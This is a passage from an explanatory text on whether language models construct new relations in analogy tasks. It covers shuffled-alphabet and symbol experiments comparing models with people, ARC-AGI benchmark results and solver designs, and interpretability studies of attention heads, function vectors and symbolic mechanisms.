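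The translation helps more with some tasks than with others. In the earlier version of the study, GPT-4 with code got all 20 "fix the sequence" problems wrong by the official scoring, but 16 of its answers followed a valid alternative rule. Suppose that x y r k w changes to x y l k w, and the solver has to change t n j c q. The intended rule is to replace the letter that is out of order, which gives t n j r q. But the solver could also replace the third letter with l, which gives t n l c q. This rule is less interesting, but it fits the example. Position numbers make it easy to see which letter is out of place, but the solver still has to infer that the rule is about order.

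### Children, adults and four models from 2024

The adults in these studies might have done well on shuffled alphabets only because they were practised at tests, so Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) included children in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*. Their problems used the Latin alphabet, then the Greek alphabet, and then an arbitrary list of symbols. Part of the list runs @ % ! ^ #, so if "@ %" changes to "@ !", then "! ^" should change to "! #".

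Stevenson and colleagues tested 42 children aged seven to nine and 62 adults, and ran four models more than fifty times each on varied versions of the problems. Each alphabet had five problems, with rules such as "next letter", "two letters on" and "repeat the last letter". The people saw Greek letters, while the models saw the names of those letters spelled out. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

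| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

Children made many mistakes, but no more with the symbols than with the letters they use every day. GPT-4o was far more accurate than the children on the Latin alphabet and much less accurate on the symbols. Greek is a useful middle case because it appears in the models' training text, and most models lost less accuracy on it than on the symbols.

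Counting explains only some of this. Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models directly for the next and previous letters in each list. The models did worse when moving two places, which fits their trouble with the "two letters on" problems. Claude 3.5 answered these direct questions about equally well for all three lists, but its analogy scores still fell. When each rule appeared alone in a simple analogy, all four models could repeat a symbol, which doesn't require the list, but they had much more trouble going backwards or two places forwards.

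Between 5 and 21 percent of each model's responses followed a literal rule that people never used, such as replacing the last letter with c because the example ended in c. These answers are valid, and counting them as correct would put GPT-4o ahead of the children over all three alphabets, 78 percent to 66. But the literal rule doesn't require knowing any alphabet, so these answers don't show that the model could use the new one.

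Stevenson and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't build a working representation of a new alphabet as they read it. They connect this with evidence, discussed in a later chapter, that models lack a single internal form of "previous" and "next". The experiment supports the conclusion for the models and conditions it tested. It used four models released in 2024 and limited their replies to ten tokens, which left no room for written reasoning. The children could look back and forth along the list for as long as they liked. Webb and colleagues had already found that written reasoning helped GPT-4 somewhat, so the limit probably lowered the models' scores.

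### Newer models on the same problems

Long and colleagues tested five newer models, each from a different company, on the kind of problem Hodel and West used. They used 1,200 problems per model configuration, 100 for each of the six tasks at each step size, and marked an answer correct only if it matched the expected string exactly.

| Model | Step of one (% correct) | Step of two (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
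| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.17 | 97.33 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50 | 85.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67 | 76.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33 | 62.67 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67 | 29.50 |

GPT-5.4 solved 584 of 600 problems with a step of two, or 97.3 percent. People in the earlier study got 51.5 percent right, and four of the five models beat that figure. The comparison with people is loose because Long and colleagues tested no people themselves, but the improvement over GPT-4, which got 21.7 percent right, doesn't depend on a human baseline. A failure that looked like a basic limit of language models in 2023 had nearly disappeared in the best model three years later.

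With low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 scored 89.33 percent on problems with a step of one, about ten points below its score with high effort. Taking more time didn't guarantee a better score, since GLM-5.3 took the longest, at 63.8 seconds per problem, and did worst.

Long and colleagues don't say whether these models could run code, which matters for the dispute about counting. They report the reasoning effort for GPT-5.4 and the provider's default settings for the other models. Companies usually leave code execution off unless a developer asks for it, so the models probably worked without it. If so, GPT-5.4 did with written reasoning what GPT-4 could do only with a program. If the models could run code, the result would mainly repeat Webb and colleagues' finding with better models.

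Other evidence suggests that newer models can do this much counting in text. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a test in which six models answered letter-counting questions. They were right 80.3 percent of the time without reasoning and 99.3 percent with high reasoning effort, and two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition. The test had only five different questions, and counting letters isn't the same as finding a position in a list of 26. Still, the result makes the counting explanation of the old failures more plausible, because the same change that improves counting also improves performance on the analogies.

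The weaker models' mistakes were uneven across tasks. With a step of two, Kimi-K3 got 48 percent of the "fix the sequence" problems right, GLM-5.3 got 7 percent and Qwen3.8-27B got 3 percent, though Qwen averaged about 75 percent on the other five tasks. GPT-4 with code had usually given a valid alternative answer on this task, so some of these failures may also reflect different readings of the problem. GPT-5.4 got 98 percent of these problems right with a step of one, so a model can find the intended rule from the example.

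GLM-5.3's score fell from 58.67 to 29.50 percent when the step grew, which is harder to explain this way. A model that always moved one place would show a similar drop, because it would miss the difference between x y l w and x y l b. Long and colleagues don't report the wrong answers, so this is a guess. The two step sizes partly test the third condition for evidence of construction, that changing the first pair should change the answer to match, and GPT-5.4 passed easily.

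### The trouble with one alphabet

Long and colleagues used a single shuffled alphabet, and they acknowledge that their results may not carry over to others. The more serious worry is that the alphabet was no longer new. The problems come from the set that Webb and colleagues used, which has been online for some time, and Hodel and West published the order of the letters in 2023. The earlier version of Webb and colleagues' study also contains a step-by-step solution. A model trained in 2025 or 2026 could have learned that w follows k in this alphabet, just as it learned that l follows k in the ordinary one. The problems would then drop from degree 4 towards degree 1.

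Webb and colleagues had faced the same objection, because the GPT-4 they tested was trained on text up to December 2023. They made a second shuffled alphabet, and GPT-4 with code did about as well on it as on the first. They also tested an older GPT-4 whose training text ended before Hodel and West's problems came out. Without code, it did about as badly as the newer one. Memorisation therefore had little to do with their results.

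Long and colleagues did not run this check on the 2026 models. It seems unlikely that GPT-5.4 had memorised the answers to nearly all of the 1,200 problems, and its improvement with more reasoning looks more like calculation than recall. But a model that already knew the order of the letters would find every problem easier, even if it remembered none of the answers. A program could prevent this by shuffling the alphabet afresh for every problem, since 26 letters can be put in about 4 × 10²⁶ orders.

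Even an invented alphabet would test only part of relation construction. The order would be new, but every capable model has encountered "next", "previous" and "sort" many times and only has to infer from the example which one to use. Long and colleagues also left out the harder versions, in which the solver has to adapt the rule to a reversed or interrupted string. People did badly on those too, so a high score on them would be better evidence of a model's flexibility than a few more points on "next letter" problems.

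## Can models infer a relation that has no name from a few examples?

A stricter test than a shuffled alphabet gives the solver a few example pairs but no list or rule. The solver must work out what connects the pairs and apply that connection to a new case. This is the most direct test of relation construction, because an experimenter who makes up the relation can be fairly sure that the training text never states it. A solver that consistently gets such problems right must be using the examples.

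The examples also have to rule out competing rules. In the earlier puzzle, river:7 fits both "count the letters and add two" and "count the vowels and add five", but tea:5 fits only the first.

### Turning words into symbols

Musker and colleagues built problems of this kind from ordinary words and arbitrary symbols. In one, the solver sees seven animals and has to complete the eighth line.

| Word | Symbols |
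|---|---|
| horse | `****` |
| cat | `****` |
| ant | `!!!!!!` |
| bee | `!!!!!!` |
| chicken | `!!` |
| spider | `!!!!!!!!` |
| dog | `****` |
| human | ? |

The number of symbols is the number of legs, and asterisks mark mammals, so the answer for a human is two asterisks. Copying from the most similar example always fails, because the chicken, the other two-legged animal, has two exclamation marks, and the other mammals have four asterisks. The solver has to notice both properties and combine them in a string that does not appear in the examples. "Number of legs" and "mammal" are familiar ideas, but presumably no text pairs a human with two asterisks for these reasons.

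The study tested 194 people, most of them undergraduates at Brown University, and seven models. Three models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B, did well enough for a detailed comparison. People and models worked through four problems in a row and saw the correct answer after each one. The instructions described the symbols as "drawings" of the words and asked for only the last drawing, so the models did not write out their reasoning. The table gives the approximate percentage of answers that matched the intended one.

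| What the symbols encode | Example | People | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One category | mammal or not | 70 | 70 | 40–50 |
| Two categories | sex and generation of a family member | 40 | 70 | 40–50 |
| A number | legs | 60 | 20–30 | 40–50 |
| A number and a category | legs, and mammal or not | 50 | 20–30 | 20 |

Claude 3 Opus scored between 40 and 70 percent in all four conditions and did not differ reliably from people in any of them. This is weak evidence that Claude matched people, because only 14 to 16 people took each version. With one category, Claude's odds of a correct answer were less than half of people's, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

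The chance of guessing correctly also differs between the rows. The mammal problem has only two possible symbols, so guessing would be right half the time, and Llama's score is no better than that. The family problem has six possible strings, because male relatives get exclamation marks, female relatives get asterisks, and the number of symbols ranges from one to three depending on the generation. GPT-4's 70 percent with two categories is therefore better evidence of inference than its 70 percent with one.

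GPT-4's low scores in the last two rows probably come from difficulty with counting. It also produced the wrong number of characters in a separate check where it didn't have to relate the number to any property of a word. Webb and colleagues had also attributed GPT-4's trouble with shuffled alphabets to counting, but there are fewer alternative explanations here because GPT-4 did well when the symbols encoded categories.

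### Taking the words away

Musker and colleagues' second experiment used relations between words, such as that between dog and puppy. In one item, "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c, and "circle" with C C, and the solver has to complete "oval". The intended reasoning is that an oval is a stretched circle, just as a rectangle is a stretched square, so the answer is c c. But a solver could also reach this answer without the words, by noticing that each row of capitals is followed by the same row in small letters.

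To find out how much the words mattered, they removed or scrambled parts of the problem:

| Version | People | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols without any words | 90 | 80 | 90 | 50 |
| An unrelated last word ("lime" for "oval") | 40 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Problems that need the words | 70 | 70 | 35 | 35 |

These percentages are approximate too. The first row shows that people and the two best models hardly needed the words, so a good score on the ordinary version is weak evidence that a solver used the relation between squares and rectangles.

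The last row comes from a redesigned problem that pairs "pants" with H # H, "glove" with X # X, "torso" with V, "foot" with Z, "head" with M and "shirt" with V # V, then asks what goes with "hat". A shirt covers the torso, and its string is the torso's letter twice with a # in between. A hat covers the head, so the answer is M # M. Someone who looked only at the symbols would see several incomplete pairs and four reasonable answers, and so would have a 25 percent chance of being right. GPT-4 and Llama scored only slightly above that. Claude 3 scored about as well as people, which is the experiment's best evidence that a model from 2024 could infer an unnamed relation and use it.

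People and models differed most when the words were unrelated, as in banana, fireplace, bean and plug. People ignored the words and lost only about 15 points compared with the ordinary version, though only eight people took this version. Claude lost about 50 points and GPT-4 about 60, even though both could solve the problems when given only the symbols. Musker and colleagues infer that the models could not tell when the words were useless. Or the models may have taken the instructions literally, since anyone told that the symbols are drawings of the words has good reason to look for a connection.

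The models were also sensitive to layout. When the lines were reordered so that "rectangle" came first and "square" third, people did as well as before, but GPT-4's and Claude's odds of a correct answer were less than a fifth of people's, and Llama's were about a tenth. The relation is the same in any order, so if a solver had represented it separately from the list, its performance should not have dropped so much. Adding an irrelevant line lowered people's and models' scores by about the same amount, roughly 25 points.

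Asking Claude 3 to write out its reasoning barely helped, but more capable models did better. On the ordinary version, two small open models scored 0 and 10 percent, GPT-3 scored 50 percent, and Claude 2 scored 60 percent, while the three best models were not reliably worse than people.

### Matrices of digits

The digit matrices in the first study by Webb and colleagues use no word meanings at all. A cell can hold several digits, and a separate rule can govern each position. For example, the rows might be:

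| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 5 1 | 5 2 | 5 3 |
| 5 2 | 5 3 | 5 4 |
| 5 3 | 5 4 | ? |

The left digit stays the same and the right digit rises by one, so the answer is 5 5. In the logic problems, the third column may contain every digit from the first two. If the last row starts with 1 5 and 6 3, the missing cell is 1 5 6 3.

GPT-3 received these problems with no instructions or solved examples, and it was more accurate than the 40 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, who did the same task. In a later reply to critics, Webb and colleagues called this result their most important evidence against memorisation. They had designed the task from scratch and considered it implausible that the same or very similar problems were already on the internet.

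The problems were new, but Lewis and Mitchell explain that their rules came from other researchers' analysis of the 108 original Raven puzzles, and that there are only four kinds. Logic problems used one rule each, and the others combined up to three rules. If each of three positions follows one of the three non-logic kinds, there are only 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, apart from details such as the size of a step, so a solver that knows the four kinds has few possibilities to search.

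Lewis and Mitchell tested one version of the matrices with the empty cell moved away from the bottom right corner and another with the digits replaced by other symbols. People did well on both. The GPT models did worse when the empty cell moved, but the symbols made little difference. Someone who has worked out the rule for a row can fill a gap anywhere in it, so the worse performance suggests that the models' grasp of the rules depended on the usual layout. It may also reflect the order in which language models generate text. When the gap is at the end, the missing digits are the next tokens, but a gap in the middle requires the model to use cells that come after it.

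A high score does not show whether a model solves these problems as people do. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026), which uses the digit matrices as its example, recommends comparing models with people on accuracy, response times and kinds of error as the problems become more complex. Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3's results resembled the students' in several ways, but similar results can come from different methods.

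### A new rule for every puzzle

The digit matrices reuse a few rules many times, whereas each puzzle in ARC-AGI, a set devised by the AI researcher François Chollet, has its own rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and has to make the same change to a new grid. Each puzzle is an analogy with several example pairs instead of one.

Real puzzles use two-dimensional grids, but a made-up version with a single row works the same way. The numbers stand for colours, and 0 is an empty cell.

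| Before | After |
|---|---|
| 0 2 2 2 0 5 0 | 0 5 5 5 0 0 0 |
| 7 0 0 3 3 0 0 | 0 0 0 7 7 0 0 |
| 0 6 6 0 0 0 9 | ? |

The long bar takes the colour of the single cell, and the single cell disappears, so the answer is 0 9 9 0 0 0 0. The second pair is needed because the first also fits a rule in which the bar takes the colour of the rightmost cell. In the second pair the single cell is on the left, which rules this out.

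ARC-AGI has three versions. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles than ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with turn-based games that have no instructions and no stated goal. The player has to find out what each action does, so it collects its own examples instead of receiving them. The table combines scores from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, with those that *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports for the foundation's standard set-up. All scores are percentages.

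| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, best set-up | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 | 70.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5 | 91.3 | 97.5 | 49.8 |

In 2025, the winning entry in the foundation's yearly contest solved 24 percent of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at 20 cents per puzzle, and in 2026 the winner solved 91.25 percent. Contest entries have to run offline on limited hardware, so their scores are not directly comparable with those in the table, but both sets of scores rose steeply.

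The two columns for ARC-AGI-3 differ in what the model keeps between moves. In the standard set-up, it keeps only the notes it writes, while in the other it also keeps its earlier reasoning. The model is the same in both, so the gap of about 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra reflects memory more than its ability to infer rules.

People can solve all of the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. A full run in the standard set-up cost $26,098 and scored 62.7 percent, while the best run in the other set-up cost $18,817 and scored 99.9 percent. More reasoning made the standard run cheaper because the model needed fewer moves. At medium effort, the run cost $48,090 and scored 38.6 percent.

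A model that does well on puzzles with given examples may still do poorly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. According to ARC Prize, the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1 percent on ARC-AGI-2, but 5.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The games require a player to explore, guess the goal and plan, as well as infer relations from examples.

### Programs and direct answers

Many of the best contest entries write programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one built on an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. For each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, several agents separately write and test programs that turn the "before" grids into the "after" grids. Another agent then inspects the solutions and revises the answers. For the ARC-AGI-3 games, each agent tests guesses about the rules with short bursts of moves and keeps files of confirmed rules,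 rejected guesses and useful scripts. The system scored 87.22 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3 on the contest's public leaderboards.

Other systems work similarly. The leading ARC-AGI-3 entry in mid-2026, The Duck by Tufa Labs, turns the game state into Python variables and plays by writing and running code, according to ARC Prize. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes Retrodict, an agent that must check each proposed rule against all its past observations before making another move. Another system, Tycho, can have a program built that imitates the game and use it to plan. Tycho solved all the public games for $2,986.

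Some solvers don't write code. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules, in a shorthand it invented as it went. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, instead trained a small network from scratch to predict the output grid token by token, and it scored 44 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Large language models that answered without written reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, so much of language models' success on the benchmark seems to come from the intermediate steps.

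A written rule is better evidence than a correct answer alone that a model has constructed a relation. If the rule is a program, researchers can run it on every example to check that it reproduces them, and read it to see whether it captures the intended relation or relies on a coincidence. In the made-up puzzle above, a program that copies the colour of the single cell and one that copies the colour of the rightmost cell both solve the test row, but only the first also fits the second example.

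### A choice from a stock of known operations?

A rule that nobody has written down may still consist of operations that every solver knows, such as "recolour", "count", "repeat" and "remove". On this view, the solver tries operations from a list until one fits the examples, and doesn't build a relation. This objection applies most strongly to the digit matrices, because their list of operations is so short.

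ARC-AGI is open to the same objection. Its designers restricted the puzzles to basic ideas such as objects and counting, which they call core knowledge, so that nobody would need school learning to solve them. Vakde goes further and says that every concept in the evaluation puzzles already appears in the public training puzzles.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network. AlexNot searches for the shortest program that explains the examples, guided by pattern-matchers for core knowledge that its designers supplied. It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of computing time per puzzle. A hand-made stock of pattern-matchers and a search are therefore enough for some puzzles, and a larger stock or a longer search might solve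 more.

Language models have a far larger stock of operations, and developers can also train them on many artificial puzzles made from the same kinds of operation. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concluded that the leading models' performance still depended on how well their training covered the relevant knowledge. It warned that this had led to new forms of contamination, in which a model benefits from training on material like the test. The much higher scores from late 2026 don't refute this explanation, since wider coverage would also raise scores.

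The objection is weaker when a rule combines several operations. A solver that knows 50 operations can form 2,500 two-step rules and 50⁸, or about 39 trillion, eight-step rules, which is more than the 15 trillion tokens of text that Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1. Many of these rules would be pointless or equivalent to shorter ones, but the number of distinct rules still grows far too fast for a solver to have stored them all. A solver that finds a long rule must therefore have assembled it from stored operations, which counts as constructing a relation.

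A test could use this to separate selection from construction. It would first check that the model can apply each operation alone, then increase the number of steps. If a model gets each step right 95 percent of the time and can combine operations freely, it should solve about 90 percent of two-step problems (0.95²) and 81 percent of four-step problems (0.95⁴). A model that had stored only single operations would fail on two-step problems. A model that had also stored common combinations would do well on those but badly on rare combinations of the same length, so the test would need both kinds. Each puzzle would also need to be new and include enough examples to rule out the shorter alternatives.

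Demanding a relation with no familiar parts would be unreasonable, because a solver can extend a relation to a new case only by finding a regularity in the examples that it is able to describe. If an experimenter paired words at random, a person or a model would have nothing to infer. ARC Prize is aiming for a middle ground with ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027. Faisal reports that its tasks will require creating new ideas instead of applying known ones.

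Invented words would help in another way. The animals in Musker and colleagues' problems come with everything a model has read about them, while an invented word comes with nothing, so the prompt has to supply its properties. One such problem could state these facts, in random order:

- A mivo eats plims.
- Plims grow on gorbs.
- A fenk eats sorns.
- Sorns grow on drals.

The solver then has to complete mivo:gorb::fenk:?. The first pair links an animal to the thing its food grows on, so the answer is "dral". A solver that picked the word most associated with "fenk" would answer "sorn", because the two appear in the same sentence. Changing the first pair to mivo:plim makes "sorn" correct, which tests whether the solver uses the first pair. No training text could have linked a fenk to a dral, and the random order of the facts guards against solutions that depend on layout. "Eats" and "grows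 on" are still familiar relations, and four facts make an easy problem, but a program could generate longer chains with new words each time.

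## What happens inside a model when it solves an analogy?

The tests in the previous chapters score a model's answers, but a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. One program could store a table of sums while another adds numbers digit by digit, and both would answer "27 + 48" correctly. We could tell them apart by asking for a sum too large for the table, or by looking at what each program does while it runs.

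Researchers can look inside a language model if its developers publish the parameters, as Meta does for Llama, Google for Gemma and Alibaba for Qwen. They can record the numbers the network calculates while producing an answer, change some of them and see how the answer changes. If a model stores a relation such as "is the opposite of", its internal activity should contain a representation of it that works for many pairs of words. Some parts of the network should respond to the roles words play in the prompt, whatever the words are, if the model works out the relation from the prompt. Developers keep the parameters of the strongest models private, so nearly all of this evidence comes from smaller ones.

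### Attention heads

Each layer of a language model has many separate units, called attention heads, that carry out attention. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, or 5,120 heads in all.

At every position, a head calculates short vectors called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier positions and gives a high weight to those that match. It then multiplies the values by the weights and adds the results to the current vector. The queries and keys determine where the information comes from, and the values determine what the head passes on.

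Attention heads specialise. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes a 2019 study of the model BERT, in which some heads linked verbs to their direct objects and others linked nouns to words such as "the". The best-known type is the induction head, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If a story mentions "Zanfir Okoro" and later repeats "Zanfir", an induction head finds the earlier "Zanfir" and makes "Okoro" more likely to come next. This copying requires no relation between the two words, so a study of analogy has to rule it out as an explanation.

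### Copying activity from one run into another

To find out which heads matter for a task, researchers use *activation patching*, which copies activity from one run of the model into another. For opposites, it works like this:

1. They run the model on an intact prompt, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?", and record the output of every head.
2. They run it on a scrambled prompt, such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?". The examples no longer share a relation, so the model gives the answer "dirty" a low probability.
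3. They run the scrambled prompt again, but replace the output of one head with its average output from many intact prompts.
4. They measure how much the probability of "dirty" rises. If it goes from 0.02 to 0.10, the effect of that head is 0.08.
5. They repeat this for every head and average over many prompts.

Most heads have almost no effect, and a few have a large one. Patching shows that a head's output is enough to change the answer. To test whether the model needs the head, researchers remove it, usually by setting its output to zero, and check whether the model gets worse.

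### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Eric Todd and colleagues used patching to show that a model can represent a whole task in one list of numbers. They added up the average outputs of the most effective heads and called the sum a *function vector*. Adding the function vector for opposites to the model's activity while it reads "fast:" tends to make it answer "slow", even with no examples in the prompt.

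The evidence suggests that function vectors work differently from the parallelogram rule, which treats a relation as a fixed step from one word to another, though the two look a little alike. When Todd and colleagues added function vectors in the late layers, the vectors had almost no effect, although a simple step towards the answer should still work there. The researchers explain this by proposing that the vector refers to a function, which later layers carry out. Function vectors had the strongest effects in the largest models they tested.

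Function vectors and the matrices that approximate relations such as "plays the instrument" both show that a model can represent a relation separately from any one pair of words. Function vectors are good evidence that models retrieve stored relations, since the relations they capture, such as opposites and capitals, are among the most common in text.

### Does a stored relation look the same in every format?

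Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested whether function vectors work across question formats and languages, as a person's understanding of "opposite" does. They tested two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models on seven relations, including opposites, causes and plurals, each in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice in English.

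A relation's function vector from open questions was almost unrelated to its function vector from multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question were very similar (average cosine 0.90), even when the relations differed. A function vector therefore contains much information about the form of the answer.

Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads that respond to the relation itself. They compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts and scored the head on whether prompts with the same relation gave similar outputs regardless of format. They added up the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to get a *concept vector*. In all four models, none of the five highest-scoring heads was among the five with the most effect in patching.

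They compared the two kinds of vector on prompts that mix examples of opposites with examples of translation into French. With no vector added, on a prompt whose last word was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave 49 percent probability to the start of the French word *salé* and 2 percent to "sweet". The table shows which token gained the most probability when they added a vector for opposites, and the gain in percentage points.

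| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open question | sweet (+56) | sweet (+49) |
| French, open question | "su", the start of *sucré* (+31) | sweet (+54) |
| English, multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | sweet (+35) |

The function vector from the French questions pushed the model towards a French opposite, and the one from the multiple-choice questions pushed it towards the opening bracket of an answer such as "(b)". The concept vector led to "sweet" each time.

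However, concept vectors alone have little effect on a model's answers. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, an earlier study by the same three researchers, tested Llama 3.1 70B with no examples in the prompt. The model reached 58 percent accuracy with an added function vector and 2 percent with an added concept vector. The concept vector also sometimes matched the right relation when the model answered wrongly. The experiments don't show whether concept heads detect a relation that other heads then act on or are a backup that the model seldom uses.

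Either way, the answers don't depend mainly on the most general form of the relation. This could help explain why layout changes hurt models more than people in the puzzles with animals and symbols, though nobody has tested that link directly.

### The missing "next"

The 2025 study also looked for concept vectors for "previous" and "next", using three kinds of task. One used familiar lists, such as Monday → Tuesday and seven → eight. The other two used rows of letters or words with a marker. For example, in the row ". a c . * b . d", the nearest letter before the asterisk is c and the nearest letter after it is b.

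For opposites and categories, the best head in Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.75 on a scale where 1 means that its outputs group perfectly by relation. For "previous" and "next", no head scored above 0.16, and the outputs grouped by the kind of list instead. The model still solved 98 percent of the problems with familiar lists and 62 percent of those with markers, so it could evidently find the next item without a single shared representation of "next". Opiełka and colleagues connect this with the failures on shuffled alphabets, because a procedure tied to the ordinary alphabet doesn't help with a new one.

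Other results complicate this. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) cites work from 2024 that found "successor heads" in several language models. The same heads turn a number into the next number and a weekday into the next weekday. A model could have these heads and still lack a general "next", because it can memorise the order of numbers and weekdays but has to work out the order of a row with an asterisk from the row itself.

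The search could also have missed a more complicated form of "next". It looks for similar vectors, which "next" might not produce if it works as a rotation, as it does when the months lie on a loop. The study covered only two Llama models, and the 2026 follow-up left out "previous" and "next". GPT-5.4 now solves nearly all problems with a shuffled alphabet, so the missing "next" in Llama 3.1 was not a permanent limit of language models.

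### From words to roles

Function and concept vectors concern relations that a model learned in training. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues instead studied rules over meaningless tokens. One of them, Taylor Webb, had earlier argued alongside Holyoak and Lu that GPT-3 can reason by analogy.

The prompt contains two complete lines and one unfinished line:

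- iac ilege iac
- ptest yi ptest
- ks ixe ?

The answer is "ks", because each line ends with its first token. Yang and colleagues call this rule ABA. They also used ABB, in which each line repeats its second token at the end. They drew the tokens at random, so word associations don't help. An ordinary induction head would not help either, because it copies what followed a token's earlier occurrence, and "ixe" has not appeared before.

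Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of head solve the problem in turn:

1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in the early layers, replace tokens with roles. At the second "iac", such a head finds that the token matches the one at the start of the line. It passes on the position of the match instead of the token itself, which marks "iac" as having role A. The same happens at the second "ptest", so both complete lines now read A B A.
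2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in the middle layers, continue the pattern of roles. At the end of the prompt, they draw on the last position of each complete line, find role A both times, and predict that A comes next.
3. *Retrieval heads*, in the late layers, turn the role back into a token. They find the token that has role A in the unfinished line and copy it, which gives "ks". Their name has nothing to do with relation retrieval, since they fetch a token from the prompt.

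### Testing the three stages

To check that the early and middle heads carry roles, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts with the same answer but different rules:

| Prompt | First line | Second line | Unfinished line | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |

They copied the output of one head from the ABB run into the ABA run. If the head carries the token "ks", the prediction should not change, because the answer is "ks" in both runs. If it carries the role, the prediction should change from A to B, which is "ixe" in the ABA prompt. To find the heads that carry the token, they used a second pair of prompts that kept the rule and swapped the last two tokens.

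They scored each head by how far the copy shifted the model from "ks" towards "ixe":

score = (ixe − ks, after patching) − (ixe − ks, before patching)

Here "ixe" and "ks" stand for the model's raw scores for the two tokens, before it turns them into probabilities. If the scores are 6.0 for "ixe" and 10.0 for "ks" before patching, and 6.4 and 9.8 after, the result is −3.4 − (−4.0) = 0.6.

Llama 3.1 70B got 95 percent of these problems right when given two complete lines. Only a few of its heads had reliable scores, and they appeared in the predicted places. The role test found heads in the early layers at the last token of each complete line, and others in the middle layers at the end of the prompt. The token test found heads in later layers. When Yang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they removed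 other heads from the same layers, they had to remove nearly all of them to get the same result.

The roles are not perfectly separate from the tokens, since the outputs of the early and middle heads contained some information about which tokens the prompt used. But a small program trained to read the rule from these outputs was over 98 percent correct on prompts with entirely new tokens.

These results also explain part of what function vectors are. The heads that continue the pattern of roles were nearly the same heads that produce function vectors (correlation 0.86) and mostly differed from the ordinary induction heads (0.11).

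Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 12 more models. The Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models all had the three kinds of head, but the four GPT-2 models, from 2019, did poorly on the task and showed little sign of symbol abstraction heads. Yang and colleagues suggest that these heads may appear only in models that are large enough or trained on enough data. Small size alone probably doesn't explain the GPT-2 result, because *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that a two-layer model can complete abstract templates after training on sequences made from them.

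In Llama 3.1 70B, the same three stages appeared on letter strings and on word pairs that were synonyms or opposites. But the attention heads that mattered most for word pairs were largely different from those for the other tasks, and partly differed between synonyms and opposites. The model therefore seems to reuse the same general stages more than a fixed set of heads.

### Do the examples build the rule or select it?

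Yang and colleagues think their results conflict strongly with the view that language models only retrieve approximate matches from their training. They are right that no stored pair of tokens could produce "ks". But the model may not construct the rule from the examples, because "repeat the first item" could be a routine it already had.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) studied this question in three smaller models by varying the number of complete lines in the prompt. Gemma 2 2B got 17 percent of the ABA problems right with one complete line and 99 percent with ten. Mostly the same attention heads mattered however many lines there were, and their effects grew up to eightfold as lines were added.

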